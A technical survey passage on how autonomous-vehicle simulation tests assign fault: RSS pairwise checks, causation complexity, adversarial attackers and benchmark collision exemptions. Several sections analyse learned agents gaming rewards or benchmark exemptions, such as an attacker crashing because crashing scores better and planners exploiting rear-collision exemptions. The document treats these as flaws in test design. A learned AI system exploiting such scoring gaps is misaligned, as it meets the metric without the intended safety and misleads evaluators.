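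A proof can't show that the labels match what people mean by fault, so testers also need to check the collisions that the rule excludes. They could run an unrestricted search, take a random sample of the collisions labeled "not at fault", and have engineers examine them without seeing the labels. If the engineers find no defects in 300 of these collisions, the testers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the excluded collisions reveal a defect, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. If the engineers find many defects, the rule is excluding too much.

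Two teams could also formalize the same traffic code independently and apply their rules to the same collisions. The disagreements about fault that remained after the teams corrected their mistakes would show where the law leaves the decision to whoever writes the formula.

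## How the work grows with more road users and more exceptions

A city junction can easily hold ten road users besides the ego vehicle, and a traffic code can contain dozens of exceptions, so the possible combinations run into the millions. Whether a fault rule can cover them depends on what is growing, which could be the length of the rule, the number of cases in which it has to be right, or the time a computer takes to check one trajectory. A rule that is short and quick to check may still have to be right in a billion cases.

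### Length, cases and checking time

"Keep a safe distance from every other road user" is one sentence, whether there is one other road user or a hundred. To check it, a computer compares the ego vehicle with each of the others in turn. The numbers grow much faster if a rule has to consider combinations:

| What the rule has to consider | With 10 others | With 20 others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The ego vehicle and each other road user | 10 | 20 |
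| Every pair, including pairs without the ego vehicle | 55 | 210 |
| Every group of others who might jointly be to blame | 1,023 | 1,048,575 |
| Every combination of routes, if each of the others has three | 59,049 | About 3.5 billion |

Similarly, a rule with 20 exceptions, each of which may or may not apply, has $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 combinations. The formula needs only 20 extra lines, and a computer can compare a trajectory with them almost instantly. Confirming that the verdict is right for every combination is much harder. An engineer who spent one minute on each would need about two years without a break. The real number of combinations is lower because some exceptions rule each other out, such as one for highways and one for crosswalks. If exceptions interfere only in pairs, the engineer has 190 pairs to check, which takes about three hours at the same pace.

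Collin and colleagues argue for rulebooks because a rulebook stays the same however many scenarios it has to cover. They consider it practically impossible to specify a vehicle's behavior scenario by scenario, and warn that such a specification could overlook combinations of requirements that the vehicle can't satisfy together. But a short rulebook doesn't guarantee sensible rankings. The rulebook that left a vehicle waiting forever behind a parked car had only three rules.

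In *Specification and Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Bozga and Sifakis (2021) write traffic rules in a logic with variables that stand for vehicles. To check a rule against a scene, a computer tries every combination of the vehicles present in place of the variables. With 11 vehicles, a rule with two variables takes 121 substitutions, and a rule with three takes 1,331. This is manageable as long as each rule has only a few variables.

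Bozga and Sifakis also consider whether any road layout and arrangement of vehicles could satisfy a given formula. This problem is undecidable, meaning no program can solve it for every formula, but they identify a restricted part of the logic for which a program can. A tester who uses the full logic may therefore have no automatic way to check beforehand whether a fault rule's duties contradict each other, even though the tester can apply the rule to a recorded run.

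### How RSS avoids the combinations

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) needs only one pairwise check for each other road user, so ten others take ten checks. Each check can set an upper limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration. For example, the car ahead may be so close that the ego vehicle must brake at 4 m/s² or harder, which limits its acceleration to at most −4 m/s². The check for another car may rule out speeding up (at most 0), while the remaining checks allow normal driving (at most 2). If the ego vehicle obeys the strictest limit, −4, it obeys them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this a star-shape calculation.

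They treat unknown routes in the same way. If each of the ten other road users could take three routes, the ego vehicle checks every route separately and obeys the strictest limit. This takes 30 checks, instead of the 59,049 needed to check every combination of routes. It also makes the ego vehicle more cautious, because it must allow for all three of each road user's routes although each will take only one.

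The method depends on the choice of duties, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show with a counterexample. They imagine adding a duty for a car to speed up a little when someone approaches fast from behind. If the car ahead is braking at the same moment, the ego vehicle must have an acceleration of at most −4 for the car ahead and, say, at least 1 for the car behind, and no acceleration satisfies both. To resolve the conflict, a computer would have to process all the vehicles together, which takes much more computation, and the safety proof would need a different technique.

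RSS does give the car in front one duty toward the car behind, which is not to brake harder than $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$. With the values used earlier, the ego vehicle may therefore have to brake at 4 m/s² or more for the car ahead and at 8 m/s² or less for the car behind, and it can do both. But if a regulator required robotic cars to brake at 9 m/s² or more and left the upper limit at 8 m/s², a robotic car with cars ahead and behind could be unable to meet both duties.

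Steering can cause the same problem. At a junction, one pairwise check might require the ego vehicle to stay on its own route while another requires it to follow another road user's. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues avoid this by expressing every response as forward or sideways braking relative to the ego vehicle's own route.

The duty to avoid collisions that other drivers would cause can bring the contradiction back if two of them misbehave at once. One car might drift into the ego vehicle's path from slightly ahead while another comes up too fast from behind, with no room to move aside. The ego vehicle could avoid the drifting car by braking and the car behind by speeding up. Each maneuver is legal by the RSS definition, but the vehicle can't do both. A search algorithm that controls several vehicles could easily produce this situation, and the tester would have to decide which duty takes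 priority.

Researchers were still using pairwise checks in 2026, both in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* and in *ScenePilot*.

### A chain collision that pairwise checks miss

Pairwise checks can clear the ego vehicle of a collision that it could have avoided by considering two other vehicles together. For example, the ego vehicle is following a car at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 30 m behind it. A tall truck, visible to both, is stationary in their lane. The driver of the car ahead is looking at a phone, never brakes, hits the truck and stops instantly.

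Assume that the ego vehicle responds in half a second without accelerating, then brakes at 8 m/s², which is also the hardest it can brake. RSS assumes that cars ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². The two pairwise checks give these results:

- **The car ahead.** The safe distance is about 26 m, so the ego vehicle is far enough back. When the car hits the truck, it slows much harder than 10 m/s², which breaks the assumption that protects its follower.
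- **The truck.** The ego vehicle needs 71.25 m to stop. It responds as soon as the truck is that close, and would stop just as it reached the truck.

But the wrecked car, which is 5 m long, now occupies the end of that stopping distance. The ego vehicle hits it at about 9 m/s (32 km/h). If the lanes on both sides are full, the ego vehicle has no evasive maneuver, so it isn't responsible under RSS, and a tester who keeps only at-fault collisions would discard the run.

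The ego vehicle would have stopped in time if it had started braking a sixth of a second earlier. A driver who noticed that the car ahead wasn't slowing for the truck would probably have braked that early. Software that never anticipates a crash this way has a weakness engineers would want to know about, and neither pairwise check can reveal it. Checking the car ahead against the truck would show that the car's driver was at fault, but not that the ego vehicle should have allowed for the crash.

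Pairwise checks can also assign fault to the wrong vehicle. If the ego vehicle has stopped safely behind another car and a van pushes it into that car, a check of only the ego vehicle and the car ahead shows the ego vehicle accelerating when it was too close.

Checking the ego vehicle with each pair of the ten others would take only 45 more checks. But a longer chain might require checking groups of four or five, and nobody has shown at what group size a tester can safely stop.

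### How hard it is to compute causes

If a fault rule depends on what caused a collision, it is harder to avoid checking combinations of road users' actions, because applying the rule requires checking what would have happened if several of them had acted differently. Researchers have worked out how hard this is under the definition of actual causation that Chockler and Halpern use.

Their results refer to NP, a class of problems whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. Nobody knows a method that solves every problem in this class quickly, and in the worst case the known methods take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Deciding causation is a problem of this kind even in the simplest models, where every variable is yes-or-no. To show that the ego vehicle's late braking was a cause, we only need to name some changes to other people's behavior that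 would have made the late braking decisive. A computer can check a set of changes quickly, but it may have to try a great many sets to find one that works.

The difficulty depends on the version of the definition:

| Version | How hard it is to decide whether something was a cause |
| --- | --- |
| Original (2001), yes-or-no variables | As hard as the hardest problems in NP |
| Original, variables with more values | One level harder, where even checking a solution can mean solving an NP problem |
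| Updated (2005) | One level above NP, with an additional proof that the cause includes nothing superfluous |
| Modified (2015) | Back at the level of NP, with the same additional proof |

*The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) proves the result for the updated Halpern-Pearl definition, and *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) proves it for the modified one.

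The updated definition is harder to compute, but it corrects a mistake in the original. In a traffic version of an example from Aleksandrowicz and colleagues, one driver waves a second out of a side street, but the second driver stays put and a third driver hits a pedestrian. If the second driver had pulled out, they would have hit the pedestrian too. The original definition, unlike the updated one, counts the wave as a cause of the injury, because the wave would have been decisive if the second driver had pulled out and the third had stopped.

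Once a computer can decide causation, it can calculate the degree of responsibility in only a few more steps. It can test whether the degree is at least some value, and each result halves the remaining range, so a model with 550 variables needs about ten tests.

These are worst-case results, and small models are still easy to solve. With one yes-or-no variable for each of 11 road users, there are 2,048 combinations, which a computer can try in a moment. With one variable per road user for each of 50 time steps, there are 550 variables and about $10^{165}$ combinations. Working out *when* each driver should have acted differently is therefore a much larger problem than working out only *which* drivers should have.

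Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman, in *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?*, point out that users often don't need the exact degree of responsibility. To find out whether it is at least 1/3, a computer only has to try changing up to two other variables. That takes 56 tries when there are ten others, and about 151,000 when there are 550 variables in total. They consider such calculations quite feasible, but in their setting each try means evaluating a formula. If each try meant running a simulation for one second, the larger case would take about 42 hours for a single collision. The shortcut also can't distinguish a small contribution from none.

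The calculation is also fast if each variable appears only once in the formula for the collision. But one driver's mistake often matters in several ways, so its variable appears more than once. For example, late braking might cause a collision if a truck is close or if a motorcycle is close. If both are close, late braking has a degree of responsibility of 1, because braking in time would have prevented either collision. Treating "late braking for the truck" and "late braking for the motorcycle" as separate acts would make each appear only once, but each would then have a degree of only 1/2. Chockler and colleagues acknowledge that this conversion changes the answer.

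Computing the degree of blame takes even more work, because it averages responsibility over every situation the driver considered possible. The simplest method Chockler and Halpern describe goes through these situations one at a time. If the driver considered three routes possible for each of ten other vehicles, there would be 59,049 situations. A tester could instead average over 1,000 randomly chosen situations, with a standard error below 0.02. This is accurate enough for ranking collisions, but not for a verdict when the degree of blame is close to the cutoff.

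### Splitting the scene into pairs

Search algorithms that look for failures face the same growth. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) simulates an ego vehicle turning left onto a two-lane road with four other vehicles nearby. It describes each vehicle by its position, speed, lane and turn signal, which gives 900 possible states per vehicle. Two vehicles together have 810,000 states, few enough for a computer to work backward from each collision and calculate the probability of reaching it from every state, but all five together have about 590 trillion.

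The researchers therefore solved four smaller problems, each with the ego vehicle and one other vehicle. They used a neural network to combine the four answers. It learned from simulations of the full scene how much weight to give each answer in each state. The network could also learn an estimate from scratch for states where none of the four answers was good. This makes the method less rigid than a pure pairwise check, but it does not guarantee that the network will detect an interaction between two other vehicles.

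Corso and colleagues also had to reduce the number of possible disturbances. Each of the other vehicles had seven options at every time step, such as speeding up, slowing down or switching its turn signal, so four vehicles had 2,401 combinations. Letting only one vehicle act at each step left at most 28. They acknowledge that this made the possible failures less complex. Two vehicles could still take turns, since a step lasted only 0.18 seconds, but they couldn't both accelerate hard for a whole second.

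The method found many more failures than the three alternatives it was tested against. In one failure, the last car coming from the left signaled a turn but went straight, and the ego vehicle pulled out too early. One misleading driver was enough to cause this collision, so a pairwise method should find it. The experiment doesn't show how many failures requiring two such drivers the method missed.

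### Relying on traffic rights

*Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024) argues that traffic law already provides most of the simplification needed. It starts from the premise that traffic rules give each vehicle a stretch of free space and make it responsible for driving safely within it. If every vehicle does so, the whole system is safe. Interactions then run in one direction. A driver waiting at a side road has to watch the cars on the main road, but those cars don't have to adjust to the waiting driver.

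Testers can therefore examine one vehicle at a time, with only the road users it has to watch. The researchers distinguish three situations: driving along a road, merging into a lane where others have priority, and crossing a junction. In each, they say, the critical cases need only two other vehicles. One is approaching on a route that may cross the ego vehicle's, and the other is ahead on the ego vehicle's route, beyond the crossing point. The vehicle ahead matters because the ego vehicle needs room to stop once it has crossed.

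This approach also determines fault before the test begins. Li and colleagues choose only starting positions from which the ego vehicle could drive safely, and they make the other road users obey the traffic rules. If a collision happens, the ego vehicle could have avoided it and nobody else broke a rule. Their tests found accidents, software failures and traffic violations in four open-source driving systems. Most of the accidents happened because the software overestimated what the vehicle could do when it switched from approaching cautiously to crossing.

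The argument is convincing as long as everyone obeys the rules. If someone doesn't, a driver with the right of way has to adjust, and drivers influence each other again. The chain collision above is outside the method's scope because it starts with a driver who fails to brake. So are most situations in which a defensive driver makes up for someone else's mistake.

### Testing only the hardest cases

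Even with two other vehicles, a tester who tries 20 values for each vehicle's position and speed has 160,000 combinations to test. Li and colleagues reduce the number by testing the most critical cases, assuming that a vehicle that passes these will also pass easier ones. The tester might then need only the most difficult positions for each of the 400 combinations of speeds.

For example, an ego vehicle that accelerates from rest at 3 m/s² takes about 3.2 seconds to clear a 15 m crossing. In that time, a car approaching at 15 m/s covers about 47 m. The critical test therefore puts the approaching car about 47 m away, because the ego vehicle would have to wait if the car were closer and could cross more easily if it were further away.

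However, the ego vehicle might pass this test by waiting. When the approaching car is 60 m away, the ego vehicle might try to cross, pull out too slowly and get hit. A tester who ran only the harder case would miss this collision.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, a later paper by the same researchers, examines this assumption. It calls a driving system rational if passing a critical test implies passing less critical ones, and determinate if completing a maneuver from one state implies that it can also complete it from any state along the way. Most of the eight open-source systems tested lacked these properties, so a tester can't assume that passing the hardest cases covers the rest. The paper recommends designing driving systems to have both properties, which would make testing much less work.

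Computing whether a safe response existed can be as complex as designing a driving system. A tester could use a simpler reference controller, but that controller might fail in a situation that the ego vehicle could have handled. The tester would then wrongly discard a valid test.

### Building long proofs from short ones

RSS describes how to avoid a collision, but some tasks also require the vehicle to get somewhere. A vehicle that has to stop at a particular place on the shoulder could keep every safe distance and still never get there. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) describes an extension, goal-aware RSS, that covers both safety and reaching the goal.

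The method divides the task into sub-scenarios, such as changing to the next lane, changing to the shoulder, and stopping. It then works backward from the goal. To stop at the right place, the vehicle must enter the shoulder with enough room to brake. This becomes the goal of the lane change before it, which in turn determines where and how fast the vehicle must start that lane change. In symbols, the notation $\{A\}\,\alpha\,\{B\}$ means that if $A$ holds when maneuver $\alpha$ begins, $B$ holds when it ends. As *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* explains, two such proofs can be joined if the end of one matches the beginning of the next:

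$$\{A\}\,\alpha\,\{B\} \quad\text{and}\quad \{B\}\,\beta\,\{C\} \quad\text{give}\quad \{A\}\,\alpha;\beta\,\{C\}$$

This saves a lot of work when a task has several stages. If each of four stages has three versions, there are 81 possible sequences, but only 12 versions need safety proofs, provided the conditions match wherever two stages meet. The proofs can also help locate a defect, since a tester can look for the first stage whose condition the vehicle failed to meet.

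But this only reduces the work that comes from longer tasks. More road users still add work, because the proof for each stage has to cover everyone nearby. The matching conditions can also be strict, and the proof does not apply to a run that starts outside them. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* notes that someone has to derive an RSS rule for each driving scenario, so a city would need many.

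### What would show that the growth is manageable

Testers could check whether small groups of road users are enough by studying 300 collisions, each involving ten other road users and many found by adversarial searches. For each collision, they would replay the scene with every possible group of the others driving carefully, once with the ego vehicle's recorded driving and once with a careful driver in its place. That makes 2,048 replays per collision. At one second per replay, all 300 collisions would take about a week on one computer.

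The ego vehicle contributed if, for at least one group, the collision still happens with the vehicle's recorded driving but not with the careful driver. The testers would label the same collisions again using only groups of up to two others, which takes 112 replays per collision. The two labels would differ only when the ego vehicle's driving mattered but at least three other people would have had to drive differently to make it decisive. If the labels agreed in all 300 cases, testers could be about 95% confident that using only small groups mislabels fewer than 1% of such collisions.

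Testers would also have to repeat the experiment with 5 and 15 other road users to see whether disagreements become more common as road users are added. If they don't, a scene with 30 others would need 932 replays instead of about 2 billion. If they do, testers would have to use larger groups or send collisions in crowded scenes to an engineer.

A similar experiment would work for exceptions. Engineers could check a rule on every pair of exceptions, then label a sample of collisions where three or more apply at once and see whether the rule gives the same labels.

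## What happens when simulations count only at-fault collisions

Engineers don't have a complete rule for assigning fault, but they have built partial ones into search algorithms since at least 2019. These rules affect which collisions the algorithms look for. Widely used benchmarks for planning software also excuse some collisions, and this affects which software gets the better score.

### A search restricted by RSS

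Corso and colleagues tested in 2019 whether Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) could steer adaptive stress testing away from collisions that pedestrians cause. They recreated the crosswalk study with one pedestrian and changed the set $E$ of failures. At every time step, a program checked whether the car was responding as RSS requires. If $f_{\text{imp}}(\tau)$ is the share of steps in trajectory $\tau$ at which it was not, a collision counted only if that share was above a threshold:

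$$E_{\text{RSS}} = \{\tau \in E : f_{\text{imp}}(\tau) > f_{\text{crit}}\}$$

They don't give the value of $f_{\text{crit}}$, and with a threshold of this kind, whether the car is at fault can depend on the length of the run. Suppose the car fails to brake during the last 5 steps before a collision. Those steps make up 10% of a 50-step run, but only 5% if the same run starts 50 steps earlier. With a threshold of 7%, the car is at fault in the short run and not in the long one, although it drove the same way at the end of both.

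Corso and colleagues set the response time to zero because the simulated car had no built-in delay. Under this setting, a car that gets too close to someone ahead must immediately brake at 0.7 g (about 6.9 m/s²) or harder, and every time step when it fails to do so counts against it. With a response time of half a second, the car would have half a second to react before being faulted, but it would also count as too close at a greater distance. A car traveling at 11.1 m/s (40 km/h) toward someone standing in its lane would be too close at 15.5 m instead of 9 m. They warn that industrial users should choose these values with care, since they affect which failures the search finds.

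The researchers trained the search with and without the RSS condition, drew 1,000 action sequences from each version, and kept those that ended in a collision. Without the condition, the car was blameless under RSS in most of the collisions. With it, the car behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and for more than a quarter of the time in most of them.

In an example from the unrestricted search, the car slows as a pedestrian approaches, and the pedestrian walks into its side. Under RSS, the car behaved properly because the danger came from the side and the car did not move sideways. In an example from the restricted search, a pedestrian walks out in front of the car and the car doesn't stop.

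An engineer would rather see the second collision. But the researchers used the same rule to select the collisions and to judge them, so the shift shows only that a search can find RSS violations when it is rewarded for them, not how many of those violations reveal a defect. In the second example, the car failed to stop because of sensor errors that the search itself had selected. The researchers also used only the basic distance rules and left out the duty to evade, so a car that could easily have avoided a collision caused by someone else's mistake would still count as blameless.

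The reward also seems to contain a misprint. The original penalty for a run without a collision grows with the final distance between car and pedestrian. Corso and colleagues replaced the distance with $f_{\text{imp}}$, assuming that a car that often behaves improperly is more likely to collide. As printed, however, the formula makes the penalty grow with improper behavior, which would steer the search away from such behavior instead of toward it.

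### Rewarding variety instead of fault

In a second experiment, Corso and colleagues left fault out and rewarded the search for finding failures that differed from each other. To compare two trajectories, they cut each into $n$ segments, found the center $c^i$ of each segment, and averaged the distances between matching centers:

$$D(\tau_1, \tau_2) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert c_1^i - c_2^i \rVert$$

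The scenario had two cars, one behind the other, and a pedestrian on each side of the crosswalk. A failure meant the lead car came within half a meter of a pedestrian or the other car. When the search reached a failure, its reward grew with that failure's average distance from the best failures it had already found. Both searches ran for the same number of iterations and returned 25 failures, the maximum allowed.

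| Failure | Plain search | Search rewarded for variety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The car gets too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| A pedestrian gets too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| The second car gets too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

All 25 failures from the plain search were versions of one event, in which the lead car stops well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian walks up to it. The search rewarded for variety found ten failures that point to weaknesses in the driving software, and it used no definition of fault. Corso and colleagues only had to sort the failures afterwards, which they did without stating a formal rule.

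Applying a fault filter to the plain search's results would probably have left the engineers with no collisions to examine, because a filter can remove the stopped-car cases but can't find other kinds. But most of the collisions the varied search returned were still the pedestrian's fault. A pedestrian can walk into a stopped car from many directions, and a measure based on distances between paths counts each one as new.

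The experiments don't show which approach works better, because the RSS test used a different scenario and a different learning algorithm. Corso and colleagues suggested combining the two rewards. An engineer could then use variety to spread the search out and RSS to put the most promising failures first.

### Attackers that try not to be blamed

The RSS condition restricts what counts as a failure but not how badly the pedestrian can behave. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles*, instead trained an attacking car to provoke crashes that would be the ego vehicle's fault. The attacker drives near the ego vehicle on a simulated three-lane highway and earns a reward when the ego vehicle causes a crash with any car, not just the attacker.

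Their fault rule is a short list based on RSS and traffic law. It looks at the positions of the two cars one time step, or one second, before the crash:

- If neither car is on a lane marking, the rear car is responsible.
- If one car is changing lanes and hits a car in the lane it is entering, the car changing lanes is responsible.
- If two cars move into the same lane from opposite sides, both are at fault, but the one coming from the left is mainly responsible, because Chinese law requires it to yield.

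The reward also depends on whether the responsible car tried to avoid the crash by braking hard or abandoning its lane change. The attacker earns 1 point if the ego vehicle was responsible and didn't try, and 0.5 if it did. If the other car was responsible, the attacker loses 1 point if that car didn't try, and 0.5 if it did. The values are slightly smaller when both cars share the fault.

The ego vehicle had learned to drive by reinforcement learning in ordinary traffic, with an added safety check. The researchers ran it a million times at each of three traffic densities, with and without the attacker:

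| Crashes per million runs | 10 cars | 15 cars | 20 cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ego vehicle responsible, no attacker | 51 | 69 | 45 |
| Ego vehicle responsible, with attacker | 1,172 | 755 | 677 |
| Other car responsible but tried to avoid the crash, with attacker | 657 | 448 | 598 |

With the attacker, the ego vehicle took no action to avoid 821, 500 and 473 of the crashes it was responsible for, compared with none without the attacker. Engineers would want to look at these cases first.

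Zhang and colleagues count the crashes in the last row of the table as the ego vehicle's responsibility, although they define them as the other car's fault. With 10 cars, this adds 657 crashes to the 1,172. Nearly all of the 657 were between the ego vehicle and the attacker, so an attacker trained to avoid blame still caused hundreds of crashes.

The reward may explain this. The attacker loses 0.05 points for every step in which nothing happens, and each later step counts for 10% less than the one before, so an attacker that waits forever loses $0.05/(1-0.9) = 0.5$ points in total. It loses the same amount for causing a crash, provided it brakes or abandons its lane change first. If the ego vehicle drives out of range, the attacker loses 1 point. An attacker about to lose its target therefore loses fewer points by crashing into it.

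Looking back only one second also leaves a gap in the rule. If the attacker cuts in far too closely but has just settled into the lane one second before impact, both cars count as being in the same lane, and the ego vehicle is at fault as the rear car. Under RSS, the attacker would be at fault for cutting in. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only one moment before the crash, and suggest giving the attacker a memory to implement all of RSS. Xiao and colleagues avoid this problem because they reward the CARS attacker for any collision and determine fault only afterwards, through replay.

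In one crash, the autonomous vehicle could either hit the car in front or let the car behind hit it. Its training had penalized both equally, and it hit the car in front. Zhang and colleagues see training that ignores fault as a reason for the crashes they found. But software trained only to avoid fault would always let the car behind hit it, even if that crash was much worse.

### Why planning benchmarks excuse some collisions

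In benchmarks, fault rules mostly solve a different problem, which is that simulated road users may not react to the vehicle being tested. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, a benchmark made from 1,282 hours of human driving in four cities. Planning software takes over the recorded car in a simulator, and the other road users can repeat what they did in the recording, even if the software drives differently from the human.

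In one hypothetical recording, the ego vehicle is travelling at 12 m/s with another car 15 m behind it at the same speed. In the simulation, the planning software detects something and brakes gently, at 2 m/s². A real driver behind would slow down too, but the simulated car repeats its recorded motion and hits the ego vehicle after about 3.9 seconds. The simulator caused this collision by not letting the car behind react, so the collision is not evidence that either vehicle was driven badly.

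nuPlan therefore counts a collision only if the ego vehicle could have been responsible. According to Karnchanachari and colleagues, this includes hitting something that has stopped, hitting something in front, and hitting someone in a neighboring lane while changing lanes. A collision doesn't count if someone hits the ego vehicle from behind or while it is stopped. The stakes are high, since one at-fault collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist reduces the score for the scenario to zero. Hitting a single traffic cone halves it, and an excused collision costs nothing.

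*NAVSIM*, a benchmark for software that plans from camera images, goes further in ignoring reactions. As *NAVSIM* (2024) explains, the software sees the scene once and commits to a path for four seconds, and nobody responds to anyone else during that time. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, list three types of at-fault collision:

- any collision with something stationary,
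- any collision with the front of the ego vehicle,
- a collision with its side while it is in an intersection or in more than one lane.

They give the lack of reactions as the reason for the rule. The rule uses only the positions, speeds and lanes at the moment of contact. This makes it easy to check by computer, but it also means the rule ignores everything that led up to the contact.

nuPlan also has a mode in which other vehicles react, using the Intelligent Driver Model, the same car-following formula as in the crosswalk study. Karnchanachari and colleagues say this reduces false collisions. Pedestrians and cyclists still repeat their recordings, because the researchers consider their behavior too uncooperative to model easily.

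The results of nuPlan's first competition suggest that the rule doesn't remove every false collision. Under the same fault rule, one of the top four entries scored 0.939 out of 1 for avoiding at-fault collisions when the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, and 0.969 when they reacted. The replay probably caused some of the extra collisions. But part of the improvement may come from reactive vehicles braking for an ego vehicle that is driving badly.

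### Blaming the simulated traffic

Better traffic models would reduce the need for these exemptions. In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that trained the attacker, measured how well current models react. They collected 2,636 nuPlan scenarios in which the ego vehicle departs from the recording, for example by turning a different way or stopping early, and let each model control the surrounding vehicles.

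A collision counts against the traffic model only if the simulated vehicle, rather than the ego vehicle, was at fault. The program determines this from position and heading when the two vehicles first touch.

Replaying the recordings produced a collision with the ego vehicle in 83% of the scenarios. This is much higher than a typical test would produce, because the researchers chose scenarios where the recorded traffic would get in the way. On average, 0.98 simulated vehicles per scenario were at fault. The best traffic model, TrajTok, reduced this to 0.14. Even with TrajTok, a tester whose vehicle departs from the recording in busy traffic will get some collisions caused by the simulator.

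A traffic model can also look much better than it is when it controls the ego vehicle too, as in some earlier tests. The SMART model caused about 0.01 collisions per scenario when it controlled everyone, and 0.14 when the ego vehicle did something the model had not planned. Testers who want to drop the exemptions should therefore check how the traffic reacts to an unfamiliar driver, as well as whether it looks realistic.

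### A cyclist touches the side of the car

Two benchmarks from 2026 make the rules stricter for collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. In May, Distelzweig and colleagues adopted nuPlan's categories and gave them numerical thresholds. For example, another road user is ahead if they are within a 60-degree cone in front of the ego vehicle, and the ego vehicle is approaching if the gap is closing at more than 0.5 m/s. The ego vehicle counts as changing lanes only if it overlaps at least two lanes and is drifting sideways, which prevents misjudgments on curves. They also count any contact with a pedestrian or cyclist as the ego vehicle's fault.

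In November, *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tightened NAVSIM's rule in three ways. One change counts sideways contact with a pedestrian or cyclist as the ego vehicle's fault. *ReactBench-AD* also checks for collisions 100 times a second instead of 10. At 10 m/s, a car moves a meter between NAVSIM's checks, enough for a front-corner contact to be recorded as a side contact.

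The rules therefore disagree about a simple case. A moving cyclist touches the side of a moving ego vehicle that is keeping to its lane:

| Rule | Between junctions | Inside an intersection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RSS conditions used by Corso and colleagues | Not at fault, if the sideways gap became unsafe last | Not at fault, on the same condition |
| nuPlan | Not at fault | Not at fault |
| NAVSIM | Not at fault | At fault |
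| Distelzweig and colleagues | At fault | At fault |
| ReactBench-AD | At fault | At fault |

ReactSim-Bench isn't in the table because its rule judges the simulated traffic and gives no verdict on the ego vehicle.

The right verdict isn't obvious, because different events can lead to the same collision. The cyclist may have swerved into a car that was giving them plenty of room, or the car may have been passing so closely that a small wobble caused the collision.

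Fault is harder to attribute when a simulation replays recorded traffic, because the recorded road users don't react to the ego vehicle. A car 1.9 m wide in a lane 3.5 m wide can be up to 0.8 m to either side of the center without leaving the lane. Suppose the human driver kept 0.8 m to the left while passing a cyclist, who moved out around a parked car and came within 1.5 m of the driver's car. If the planning software keeps 0.8 m to the right, the ego vehicle is 1.6 m closer to the cyclist's recorded path, and the cyclist touches its side. nuPlan and NAVSIM don't count this collision as at-fault, although the software gave the cyclist no room. But a real cyclist might have seen the ego vehicle so close and waited behind the parked car, avoiding the collision.

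Always blaming the ego vehicle catches software that passes too closely, but it also produces false alarms in collisions with the road users least able to react in the simulator. In Distelzweig and colleagues' benchmark, pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements, so the rule would seem to blame the vehicle even when a recorded pedestrian walks into it while it is stopped. This affects only the benchmark's reported rate of at-fault collisions, since any collision already reduces the score to zero.

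False alarms matter more in a benchmark than in a search, because nobody watches the thousands of scenes behind a benchmark score. They probably don't affect all software equally, so they can change the ranking. Software that drives differently from the recorded human will run into more of the recorded traffic, even if it drives better.

The numerical limits can also excuse collisions that nobody meant to excuse. If the ego vehicle hits a moving car directly ahead while closing the gap at 0.4 m/s, Distelzweig and colleagues' rule doesn't treat it as approaching. The rule then classifies the contact as a sideways collision, for which the ego vehicle is at fault only if it is changing lanes.

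### Does planning software take advantage of the exemptions?

The exemption for rear collisions is easy to exploit. Suppose the ego vehicle moves into the next lane at 10 m/s, 5 m ahead of a truck doing 15 m/s, and the truck hits it from behind a second later. NAVSIM doesn't count the collision, and its measure of time to collision also ignores vehicles behind, so the software still gets credit for the progress it made. Under Distelzweig and colleagues' rule, the ego vehicle would be at fault only if it was still changing lanes when the truck hit it.

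The best available evidence on what driving software can ignore comes from *NAVSIM*, where a system that used only a wide front view scored 83.8 out of 100. Two systems with eight cameras covering every direction scored 83.4 and 84.0, and one that added a laser scanner to the front view scored 84.0. The researchers suspect that rear sensors matter little because counting only at-fault collisions excludes many collisions from behind. That is plausible, but the scores don't prove it, because a car going forward for four seconds also has less need for rear sensors.

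Software trained directly on the benchmark's score would have the strongest reason to exploit its exemptions. Theodoridis and colleagues tested two such systems, ReCogDrive and SimWAM, although with a different question in mind. They inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into real camera images, at a point the ego vehicle would reach within two seconds, and measured how often seeing it led the software to a safe path. They found that this became rarer as training went on and the NAVSIM score rose:

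| System and training stage | NAVSIM score | Extra safe paths, standing pedestrian | Extra safe paths, stationary car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReCogDrive, language model trained on driving | 84.1 | 5.0 points | 10.4 points |
| ReCogDrive, after imitating human drivers | 86.5 | 1.4 points | 4.9 points |
| ReCogDrive, after training on the NAVSIM score | 90.8 | 0.6 points | 3.3 points |
| SimWAM, after imitating human drivers | 90.3 | 2.1 points | 6.1 points |
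| SimWAM, after training on the NAVSIM score | 91.9 | 1.3 points | 4.1 points |

The figures are for objects two seconds away and starting speeds below 20 km/h. They are a reason for caution about relying on the score, but they don't show that the systems learned to exploit the fault rule. NAVSIM counts a collision when the front of the car hits someone standing in the lane, and the largest drop came before ReCogDrive was trained on the score. A likelier explanation is that ordinary driving data contain few emergencies, so the software learns little about them.

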